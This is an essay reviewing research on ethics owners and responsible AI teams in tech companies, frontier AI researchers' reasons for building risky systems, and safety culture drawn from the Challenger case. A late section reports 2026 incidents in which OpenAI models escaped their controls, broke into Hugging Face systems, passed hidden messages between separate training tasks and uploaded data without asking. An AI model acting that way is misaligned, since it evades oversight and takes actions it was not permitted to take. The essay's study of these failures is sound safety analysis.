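An engineer who has an ethical concern but no power to act on it might get further if the company employed someone to hear it. Technology companies began to create such jobs in about 2018, when, according to Deng and colleagues, most of them started to engage actively with responsible AI. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls the people in these jobs "ethics owners". The "owner" of a project in a technology company oversees it across departments but is not solely responsible for it, so the term leaves open how much responsibility stays with the engineers.

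### Three beliefs that shaped the job

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people from well-known companies, each with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Two were outspoken employees who did not supervise anyone, and the others led teams or projects and had duties that included ethics. The researchers also went to meetings of ethics owners and drew on their own earlier fieldwork. Nearly all the interviewees said their jobs existed because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data.

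One ethics owner at a company that sold software to other businesses gave talks, ran workshops and reviewed products. She also looked for ways to turn the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for rejecting customers. Someone at her company had therefore taken on questions about customers, which the engineers in Widder and Nafus's study usually left to somebody else.

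Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in the industry limited what ethics owners could do. One is meritocracy, the belief that success goes to the most able, which encouraged people to think that those who had succeeded at technology could handle ethics as well. Companies trusted their engineers to notice harms, but engineers could also dismiss a possible harm as technically unrealistic. If a company assumes that good people's judgement is enough, a failure looks like one person's mistake, and the company has less reason to examine how it makes decisions.

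Technological solutionism is the belief that a better tool can fix a social problem. A management consultant said a company would have no trouble with its AI "if your data is all good" and it had checked for bias. But a company with good data would still have to decide whether it should build a system for tracking workers. Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, later described the underlying difficulty, which is that technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, while harms depend on particular settings.

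Market fundamentalism is the faith that a free market will reward the best products. For ethics owners, this meant their work had to pay for itself or at least cost little. One said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". A research leader expected people not to follow any process that got in their way and added no value, "because they don't have to". An executive feared losing ground to competitors by following rules that didn't yet exist.

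These beliefs helped ethics owners recruit engineers and managers more easily, by presenting ethics as a hard but solvable technical problem. Metcalf and colleagues accept that this made some sense, but they worry that a company that turns ethics into a routine may create an "illusion of completion". They compare this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, in which NASA staff followed their risk procedures and gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. The comparison is plausible, but the interviews were with ethics owners and campaigners, so they can't show what ordinary engineers concluded once a routine was in place.

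### From volunteers to job titles

In late 2019, much of this work was still not part of anyone's official job. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI. Eleven did it in addition to their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. When one interviewee raised unfairness or harm at work, the question "Whose job is this?" kept coming up. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models due for release. The volunteers sometimes risked their careers, and many struggled to get credit for the work in performance reviews.

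Deng and colleagues found a clear change between early and later studies. In the early ones, developers came across bias "by happenstance" or began testing for it after an informal chat. Studies since 2023 describe specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts, as well as established procedures for testing whether a system treats groups unfairly. Some teams now consider bias while still deciding what problem a model should solve. For some practitioners, good documentation counts towards their performance targets.

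This change may partly reflect who took part in the studies. Once companies employ specialists, researchers can recruit them, and specialists will describe more formal procedures than an ordinary product team would. The new jobs are also few and often insecure. Deng and colleagues report that many responsible AI teams are severely understaffed, and that their members burn out because they have to do work far outside their formal roles.

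To find out what the specialists do, Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They identified seven occupations, which cover 71 of the postings:

| Occupation | Postings | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Studies problems such as unfairness and develops solutions |
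| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Assesses a system's impact and advises on policy |
| Data scientist | 10 | Prepares data and tests models for fairness |
| Engineer | 8 | Builds tools for finding bias and safety problems |
| Manager | 7 | Brings responsible AI into products or starts a company programme |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interprets rules and deals with regulators |
| Director | 4 | Plans how the whole company will apply its principles |

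More than half of the 79 postings were for technical researchers, data scientists or engineers, so employers wanted people who could do more than write principles. The postings for managers mostly asked for technical degrees, but most of the managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media or policy. Much of the work is translating between departments, such as turning a regulation into a test that engineers can run.

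This expertise matters because well-meaning engineers can get the work wrong. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex, a mistake a specialist should recognise at once. The model can often infer sex from other columns, such as job title, and without the deleted column the engineers can't check whether the model treats men and women differently.

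### Responsibility without authority

A specialist who finds a problem may still be unable to get it fixed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Interviewees mostly described product teams as friendly, but ethics staff generally could not insist on a review. Stanford HAI, the university institute that funded the study, reports that managers sometimes refused to delay a launch for a fix.

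Ali and colleagues use the sociological term "decoupling" for the gap between a company's published principles and its daily practice. Teams may ignore a policy or follow it without much effect on the product. Deng and colleagues, for example, found companies in finance, health care and recruitment that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. They warn that AI could repeat the history of American anti-discrimination law, under which companies built personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed.

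The launch schedule was one of three features of the companies that made the gap hard to close. Product managers controlled each project's time and money, and teams often consulted ethics staff only after training the model, when changes were expensive.

Performance metrics caused similar trouble. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that allowing harmful activity on its platform would lose the company more money than limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong. When other ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.

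Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships on which ethics staff relied in place of authority. James had three bosses in a three-month internship.

Some staff worked around these obstacles by avoiding talk of ethics. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product". This approach is sensible when a fairer product is also a better one, but it helps less when the right advice is to leave AI out of a feature. Several participants had encountered such cases.

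A person who finds a problem but has no formal power to stop a launch has to object personally and take the consequences. Dave, who had started his former company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a serious problem surfaced near a launch, and he had no protection. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, said the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups. She had to stay diplomatic even when colleagues were hostile. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

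Ali and colleagues conclude that objecting is riskiest for people from marginalised groups, though 25 interviews can't measure the difference. Their evidence does show that creating a specialist post doesn't necessarily make it safer to object and may only change who takes the risk.

### Structures that help

Rakova and colleagues asked what made responsible AI work easier. Interviewees at the better organised companies mentioned internal review boards, checks built into the normal workflow, and a way to take concerns to senior management. Some companies also held teams to their commitments. Elsewhere, people relied on personal contacts, and several believed that colleagues had listened to them only because of their own seniority. One data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical concerns but said that "more senior people are making the decisions."

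The researchers then held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto a system. This would let people with concerns stop a system, but it would also let one mistaken person stop a useful product. Because the company was imaginary, the workshop could not show how often either would happen.

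A few companies already have a less drastic option. Some of Ali and colleagues' participants described a compulsory impact assessment at the start of each project, after which a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". They mostly liked it, although ethics staff would be expected to favour a process that gives their work more weight. One clear advantage over a friendly request is that a product manager in a hurry can't skip it.

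Support from leaders also seems to matter. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs about how they used generative AI. Those who reported that their leaders were committed to responsible AI had higher odds of following each of eight practices, such as testing for bias, than those who reported no supportive conditions. The largest difference was in adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The odds of doing it were about 14 times as high among people whose company had a policy on generative AI.

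The 14-fold difference is in the odds of doing adversarial testing, meaning the chance that someone did it divided by the chance that they didn't. The difference in likelihood is smaller. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, odds 14 times as high would mean that about 42% of similar people with a policy did, or roughly eight times the share. The survey also can't show that policies caused the testing, because a cautious company is likely to have both.

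### Do other people stop feeling responsible?

Moss, who co-wrote *Owning Ethics*, still thinks companies should create these jobs. In Marketplace's *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, he argues for employing someone whose whole job is to imagine the worst uses of a product and the people it might hurt. An engineer with a deadline is unlikely to find time for that, but engineers who know a colleague does it all day may stop doing it themselves.

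Smith and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that this happens. They interviewed 25 product managers, some of whom did nothing about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One, Peter, pointed to the many teams that examine a product before release and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." Managers with this belief usually worked at larger, more specialised companies, where such teams are most likely to exist. Smith and colleagues don't say how many managers held it, and product managers may be especially prone to it because they work with so many teams.

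The evidence about engineers is less direct. Some of Ali and colleagues' participants said that product teams regarded ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even when only the product team understood the model. This is the specialists' account, and their colleagues might have behaved the same way without them. The experiment by Román Almánzar and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. It found that programmers' willingness to correct bias varied with how a text described their role. But the programmers only read about specialist teams, and none had just gained one at work.

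Specialists can't fully explain why engineers pass on responsibility, because engineers did so before most companies had any specialists. Many people also don't know the specialists exist. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This is a tiny, informal sample, but the other five can't have left ethics to a team they had never heard of, or taken a concern to it.

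The evidence that specialists bring skill and better procedures is broader, since it comes from many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, but it mostly concerns what companies do rather than whether their products harm fewer people. Specialists do make some product managers feel less responsible, but the claim that they have the same effect on engineers still rests largely on argument. To test it, researchers could ask engineers which harms they consider their responsibility, and count the concerns they raise, before and after a company sets up an ethics team. The same test would suit the safety teams at frontier labs.

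The studies also suggest how a concern could pass between engineers, product managers and ethics staff without anyone acting on it. According to Smith and colleagues, engineers and ethics staff tend to see the product manager as the person who decides. The product managers they interviewed saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, and some trusted other teams to raise any problem. An engineer may therefore leave a worry to the product manager, who assumes that the ethics team has dealt with it, while the ethics team has no authority to act. The studies found these attitudes at different companies, and nobody has traced a single concern through all three roles.

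A company can solve this circular problem by giving the specialist and the engineer separate duties. In the X-ray example, the specialist could have the power to delay using the tool at a new clinic until someone has tested it there. The engineer would still have to report the errors from the company's own test and help find out why the tool does worse on an older machine.

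## How frontier AI researchers justify building systems they consider dangerous

Many researchers at frontier labs already believe their work is dangerous, without needing an ethics team to point it out. They say AI could transform the world or end in catastrophe, and discuss this with colleagues, but they keep building it. Few could justify this by calling their work merely technical, so they need other reasons to continue.

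### Interviews about AI that improves AI

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers described what they expected and feared if AI systems took over the work of AI researchers and built better successors, which then built even better ones. In the extreme version of this scenario, called an intelligence explosion, the process no longer needs people.

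| Employer | Participants |
|---|---|
| Frontier lab (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic) | 7 |
| Formerly at a frontier lab | 4 |
| University | 9 |
| Other companies | 3 |
| Non-profit organisations | 2 |

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, far fewer than the 97 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed, but their sample includes more insiders than most studies of practitioners. They invited 182 people, and found seven of the 25 participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Some of those contacts came from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the scenario seriously. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up research, what companies would do with such systems,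 and which risks and rules the participant had in mind.

Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, participants feared that regulators, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six participants worried that whoever automated AI research first would gain lasting power over everyone else, and six worried that people, including AI researchers, would lose their jobs or their relevance. Only three mentioned the commercial pressure on companies to use such systems quickly. Many of the worried participants also had doubts, and 16 of the 25 gave technical reasons why explosive growth might not happen.

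Participants also expected outsiders to see less of what the labs were doing. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten thought labs would keep the most capable research systems for themselves, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the government. The main reason for expecting labs to keep the systems was that a lab would not want to give its competitors a tool for catching up. The paper's abstract gives 17 out of 25 for a similar expectation and does not explain the difference.

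Frontier staff and academics differed most in how normal they found it to discuss the subject. Every interviewee at a frontier lab said they regularly talked about it at work, and one said that the leaders raised these worries themselves and "encourage us to think about them". A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever thought about the problem, and another said that raising it in a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas.

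Lab researchers said they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong year after year. Sceptics replied that labs depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate, and some lab staff acknowledged that committed believers tend to leave universities for the labs. People at the labs therefore have better information about current systems and a bigger stake in believing that those systems will matter. This divide is consistent with the UCL survey, in which few of the mostly academic respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry.

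Field developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude, a model made by one of the labs in the study, to sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviewers began by asking what had brought people to their research and what motivated them, but Field and colleagues do not report the answers. This gap is more serious for the question of responsibility, because the study shows that people at the labs see a danger without showing why they continue their work.

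### Reasons given off the record

The writer Jasmine Sun has asked researchers at frontier labs why they build systems they consider dangerous. She calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", but it is journalism, not an academic study. In June 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, about her hour-long, off-the-record conversations with these researchers, some of them friends and others strangers. She does not say how many interviews she did or how she chose the people. They may have spoken more frankly than they would to a university researcher with a consent form, but nobody can check what they told her or work out how common each answer was.

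Sun asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea, because they expected AI to eliminate so many jobs within a few years. She also found that lab researchers fairly commonly put the chance that AI kills everybody at around 10%. Sun said she probably wouldn't build the technology if she believed such things.

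The researchers' most common reason for building AI was the size of the benefits. They hoped it would cure all diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from jobs they dislike. Sun thinks this hope is sincere. But a researcher who accepts a one-in-ten risk of death for this future also accepts it for billions of people who have not agreed. Some of them might not want this future even if the technology worked. According to Sun, many researchers look forward to a life of leisure on a state-provided income, but that idea is unpopular with Americans, most of whom want to work.

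Many also thought that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did. They said that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would keep going. So they hoped to have some influence from inside a lab, where a worried person could at least help make the product safer.

Some people also join the labs for financial reasons. People in San Francisco joke about a "permanent underclass" of those who own no part of an AI company when human labour loses its value. Sun takes the joke fairly seriously because young workers have told her that this fear led them to seek jobs at the labs. A friend of hers at Berkeley said that about half of her doctoral cohort had decided to finish early and seek such jobs. Fear of AI's effects can therefore lead more people to join the labs, which may hasten those effects.

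One researcher can hold all these motives at once, and an interview can't show which matters most. The motives would lead to different choices if, for example, the lab moved someone from safety research to making models more powerful at the same salary. The move would give them a reason to leave if they had come for influence, but not if they had come for the shares.

Sun met a few people who did not care whether humans stay in control. At a conference workshop, one man said he was less worried about what would happen to people than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. Another influential figure cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to people next year. Sun does not say that either man worked at a lab, and she doesn't think the view is common at labs. Most remedies would fail with someone who sincerely holds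 it, because better evidence that humans might lose control would not convince them that there was a harm to prevent.

### "Doomer" as an insult

A worried researcher also has to consider what colleagues will think. Sun has written that "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster, is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She was describing investors and start-up founders more than the frontier labs, where plenty of staff hold views that would get them called doomers.

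Sun says the insult works because most of the technology industry believes that technical progress is what makes people richer and freer. It can therefore make anyone who wants to slow AI down look like an opponent of progress in general, someone who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. She says the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have also helped persuade American conservatives that AI safety is a form of "woke" regulation. Some founders advertise their lack of caution. She cites the start-ups Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything".

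Sun expects the main effect to be on which jobs young people choose. Technical safety research has kept its standing among researchers, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the dangers and partly because companies find it hard to sell a model that misbehaves. She worries more about policy and journalism, where people who take catastrophe seriously get less money and more mockery. If she is right, people who are concerned about AI face a smaller social penalty for trying to make the next model behave better than for asking whether anyone should build it.

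The doctoral student who feared looking like a crackpot had a similar problem at a university. A frontier lab may be one of the few workplaces where people can talk about human extinction with colleagues without embarrassment, which would give worried people another reason to work there.

### How preventing catastrophe became a career

Some people who feared AI did not end up at the labs by chance. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe a community that formed around several linked ideas, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. They use "epistemic culture" to mean a group's shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. In an abstract for a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, they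 list four ways the community produces knowledge and recruits members: careers advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *Episode 101*, that the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important they are, how neglected they are and how much progress seems possible. Catastrophe from AI scored well on all three, and the organisation's job board listed jobs at places including OpenAI and Anthropic. A student who wanted to do the most good could therefore follow reasonable-looking steps to a well-paid job at a company building the technology she feared.

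Forums let newcomers read and extend each other's work within days, without waiting for peer review. Forecasts give dates and probabilities to the danger, and a student who expects a crisis in five years has less reason to spend six on a doctorate. Prizes pay outsiders to attempt problems that people in the field have defined. Campus groups, fellowships and short courses connect these activities to employers, and charitable foundations pay for much of the work. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast discussion, Ahmed recalled that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's fund had paid for some professors to take a term off teaching. Some accepted the money as they would any other grant, without looking into the ideas behind it.

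This greatly widens a person's sense of responsibility. Widder and Nafus's engineers doubted that they should answer for their customers' customers, while members of this community may feel they owe something to everyone who will ever live. Yet the institutions Ahmed describes often channel that feeling into work inside the companies. She thinks the community accepts that firms will keep selling AI everywhere and rarely considers where people could do without it. She also objects to a "self-aggrandizing hero narrative" in which ordinary technical work, such as marking a chatbot's text so readers can identify it, becomes part of saving humanity.

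Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest. Some wore effective altruism merchandise while saying they just liked the community. A friend with experience of both sides warned her not to dismiss everything the community works on.

People in the community can object that the history of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Doctors also learn what they believe through training, journals and professional friendships. If AI could kill everyone, recruiting able people to prevent it would be sensible, and describing how they were recruited doesn't settle whether it could. They can also point out that the alarm has spread well beyond their own forums, most obviously to Hinton. Ahmed herself says the community is divided over regulation, and that those who would halt development until there are proper safeguards have relatively little money. Some of the harshest critics of taking a lab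 job also fear catastrophe. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, said on the same podcast that earlier reviewers had found some of the issue's papers too negative or too general about people. He thought those complaints were unfair.

The charge that the community checks its own work too little is easier to test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a pilot study by one researcher at Lancaster University, examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations in some depth. The study did not measure how often other areas of AI do better, but it suggests that members of the community are more willing to admit uncertainty than to have outsiders examine their results.

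### "Someone else will build it"

Of all the reasons that Sun heard, the claim that the technology is coming anyway does the most to relieve a worried person of responsibility. One of the privacy engineers in Bednar and colleagues' study also used it. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. They will do it about as soon and as well as I would.
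3. My refusal would therefore change nothing that matters.
4. Doing the work is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
5. Therefore I do nothing wrong by doing it.

Whether a lab could easily replace a researcher depends on the researcher. A junior engineer whose job attracted hundreds of qualified applicants can say with some confidence that someone else would do the work. A leading researcher can't, because labs have offered individuals pay packages of about $100 million, according to Sun, and no company pays that for someone it could easily replace. Even an ordinary departure usually delays the work slightly. Suppose a model would take 300 days to finish, and losing one researcher adds three days while the lab finds and trains a successor. If fifty people leave, the lab may also run out of good successors.

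When a company argues that someone will build the technology anyway, it means that its rivals will, and it is probably right that one lab's withdrawal would not end the race. But this does not show that rivals would build it just as soon and in the same way. The prediction is also true partly because everyone acts on it. Suppose two labs would each stop if the other did. Each can truthfully say that its rival is carrying on, and so both carry on. Stopping alone might then be futile, but an agreement to stop together would not be, so anyone who relies on the argument has a reason to want one.

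Field and colleagues' participants were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if a developer crossed them. One frontier researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to make people prove they were complying. Others feared that a limit set too early would block useful work, and five clearly preferred rules requiring companies to disclose what they were doing. These practical objections are serious, but a researcher who says only a common rule could stop the race, and then opposes every common rule, is doing more than accepting the race as inevitable.

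The moral premise that an act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse is even more doubtful. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can say that his own shot made no difference, but hardly anyone would excuse them both. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a case closer to that of the AI labs. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. He is offered a job researching them and knows that if he declines, it will go to someone more zealous. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that they can't treat their deepest commitments as one more item to weigh.

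The argument does excuse some people, especially when the task is not wrong in itself, someone else really would do it, and refusing would cause the person great hardship. A technician who maintains the cooling system in a lab's data centre probably has no duty to resign over the risk of superintelligence. A scientist who designs the training method has a much weaker excuse.

The argument that someone else would build AI just as soon also conflicts with the most common reason for building it, which is to bring benefits such as cures for disease. If the argument is right, those cures would arrive just as soon without the researcher, who can't claim credit for them. Researchers who think their work brings the benefits sooner have to accept that it may bring the dangers sooner too.

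### Whether a safer developer changes the outcome

Researchers who hope to influence how AI is built avoid this inconsistency, because they don't claim that their work makes no difference. They argue that AI is coming anyway but that it matters who builds it, so careful people should be among the builders. Sun describes Anthropic as in many ways a bet on that idea. A lab with a leading product can make choices that the market would not reward, and she gives the example of Anthropic's decision not to sell to Chinese companies or the Chinese government.

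Invented numbers can illustrate when the bet lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a careless lab is certain to build superintelligence first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful lab, which would run only a 10% risk, joins the race and has an even chance of finishing first. This lowers the overall risk to 15%. But its entry also makes both labs hurry. If hurrying adds six percentage points to each lab's risk, the careful lab runs a 16% risk and the careless one 26%, for an average of 21%, slightly worse than if the careful lab had stayed out. Its entry would lower the overall risk only if it added fewer than five points to each lab's risk.

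Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that being safer than one's rivals isn't enough to justify joining them, since the effect on the rivals counts too. A careful lab may also help in ways the calculation omits, such as publishing safety methods that others adopt or showing a government that a rule is workable.

The same reasoning works for an individual employee only if that employee has some influence. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour can point to a fairly direct benefit, although the tests may also help the company sell the model. Someone who makes models more capable in the hope of gaining a say in later decisions is, by their own beliefs, doing certain harm for an uncertain chance to prevent more. Critics who share the fear of catastrophe regard this as self-deception. Some employees have resigned, and those who stay could guard against self-deception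 by deciding beforehand what would count as failure, such as a release that the safety staff opposed, and leaving if it happened.

Researchers seem to have influence as a group. Sun says that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care a lot, because many of the best researchers care about it. This shows that researchers' views matter to the company, but also that it might satisfy them just by appearing to share their concern.

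### The weapons scientists at Livermore

Other scientists have built things that could kill millions of people. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons, and in the late 1980s he moved to Livermore to find out how the designers lived with their work. He could not enter the laboratory's classified areas, so he got to know people through interviews and at places such as churches and social clubs.

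The weapons scientists had thought about the ethics of their work, and not all of them were political hawks. They said that nuclear weapons prevented war and that the purpose of building them was to ensure nobody used them. Some thought the work more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies do use. New recruits tended to decide privately that the work was ethical, and life at the laboratory then strengthened that view. Gusterson saw nuclear tests as a kind of ritual as well as experiments. Designers gained standing through them, and each successful test made the scientists more confident that people could control these weapons.

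Researchers at frontier AI labs resemble the nuclear weapons scientists in Gusterson's study. Both groups have thought about the danger and justify their work by a great good, which is peace for the weapons scientists and abundance for the AI researchers. Both groups can also point to a rival who would not stop, and both have colleagues who share their reasons and can readily answer a newcomer's doubts. Gusterson's study gives reason not to assume that people who build dangerous things must be avoiding the facts.

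AI researchers are less like Livermore's nuclear weapons designers when it comes to fear. The designers mostly believed that their weapons made the world safer, and the people who expected catastrophe were largely protesters outside the laboratory. At the AI labs, the people who fear the technology are often the ones building it. Nuclear tests also gave weapons designers a sense of mastery, while years of rapid progress have left some AI researchers less sure of what is coming. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that he viewed self-improving AI as an "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, because he could not see past it.

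AI development has no close equivalent to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear weapon can deter without being launched, but AI companies make money only when people use what they build. The feared accident also differs, because an AI system could form plans of its own, which a warhead cannot do.

Finally, Livermore's scientists worked for a government and could say that elected leaders would decide whether to use the weapons. That defence was imperfect, because much about the weapons was secret, but voters could remove those leaders. Frontier labs are private companies that largely decide for themselves what to build and when to release it. Their researchers can't so easily say that the public decides, particularly if the public never sees the most capable systems, as many of Field and colleagues' participants expected.

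## How engineers' view of their role shapes safety practice in AI labs

Staff at frontier labs routinely discuss catastrophe at work, but believing that AI is dangerous in general may not help much when a particular test gives an odd result. An organisation's safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people notice such a result, report it and act on it. The nuclear industry adopted the term after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

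How engineers see their job can affect each of these steps. Engineers who think of safety as another team's task may not look for odd results. If they expect credit only for making models more capable, they may not spend time investigating the odd results they find. If they think release decisions belong to managers, they may not keep raising their concerns.

### How NASA came to accept a faulty seal

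The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

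Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) rejects the usual explanation for the launch, that managers knew the danger and gambled. Vaughan spent ten years on the case. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she used 160 interviews from the official investigation, her own interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material. She had expected to find misconduct, but she told Columbia Magazine, for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the records showed NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and followed it consistently.

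Engineers could not monitor the O-rings during a flight, so over several years they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. When the next shuttle came back safely, the fix seemed to have worked. After several rounds of this, the managers and engineers closest to the boosters regarded the joints as "an acceptable risk", as Vaughan put it in a passage quoted by Times Higher Education. She called this process the "normalization of deviance", in which a departure from a standard becomes the new standard when nothing terrible happens.

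A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. If a flaw had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the first 24 flights would still all return safely about 38% of the time. Those flights would also reveal little about the risk of launching in much colder weather than before.

By the eve of the launch, the people who objected were arguing against an accepted risk. They had to show that flying was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. If Vaughan is right, an organisation can't rely on a brave engineer to object at the last moment, because by then colleagues have learned to discount the evidence. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her view. Foam broke off its fuel tank and damaged its wing, and another seven people died. Vaughan worked on the investigation,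 and its report echoed her findings on Challenger.

Her account does not excuse the managers. Pressure to launch was one influence on their decision, and they overruled people who turned out to be right. She started from a disaster, so her study can't show how often organisations get used to a fault that never hurts anyone.

### Getting used to a warning, or never seeing it

In July 2026, OpenAI models that staff were evaluating escaped their intended controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the earliest dated from October 2025. Some look like smaller versions of the July incident. Models had used an internal software store as a message board to pass answers between training tasks that were supposed to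 be separate, and had uploaded data to public websites without asking the user.

OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had lacked the controls to catch these incidents, which suggests that it failed to look for them. That differs from what Vaughan calls normalization of deviance at NASA, where engineers looked at the O-rings after every flight and got used to what they found. OpenAI's engineers could not have got used to messages that nobody had read. Vaughan's explanation would fit much better if records later show that engineers noticed the messages and were not concerned.

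People who can't see a problem need a different remedy from people who see it and treat it as normal. Better monitoring helps the first group, but it may only show the second group more of what they already accept.

### Who is supposed to be looking

Engineers may also not look for problems because they assume someone else is doing it, like the product managers who trusted that other teams had approved a release. Frontier labs have employed people specifically to work on catastrophic risks, much as other companies employ ethics owners. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized the teams that do this work.

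OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, lost both of its leaders in May 2024. The company then dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI) resigned that October and other departments absorbed his team. In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Goryachev (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, writes that senior staff in several teams now do those tests.

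Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures from OpenAI, including the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team before becoming chief futurist. The list does not show why they left, and people also change jobs for ordinary reasons.

Folding a safety team into the rest of the company might put specialists beside the people training the models, who would then find it harder to treat safety as another team's job. Or it might leave each group assuming that another had run the test. These changes are evidence of what the managers who made them thought about company structure, and perhaps about priorities. Researchers would have to ask engineers to learn what they believed before or after the changes.

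### Computing power and prestige

Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, explained his resignation in a series of public posts. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Decoder, he also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Obsolete, citing Fortune, reports that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

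Safety researchers who lack computing power can't run large experiments, so they publish less and have less to show at their next review. That gives ambitious colleagues a good reason to join a different team. A shortage of computing power could therefore lower the standing of safety work even if everyone at the company thought the work was important.

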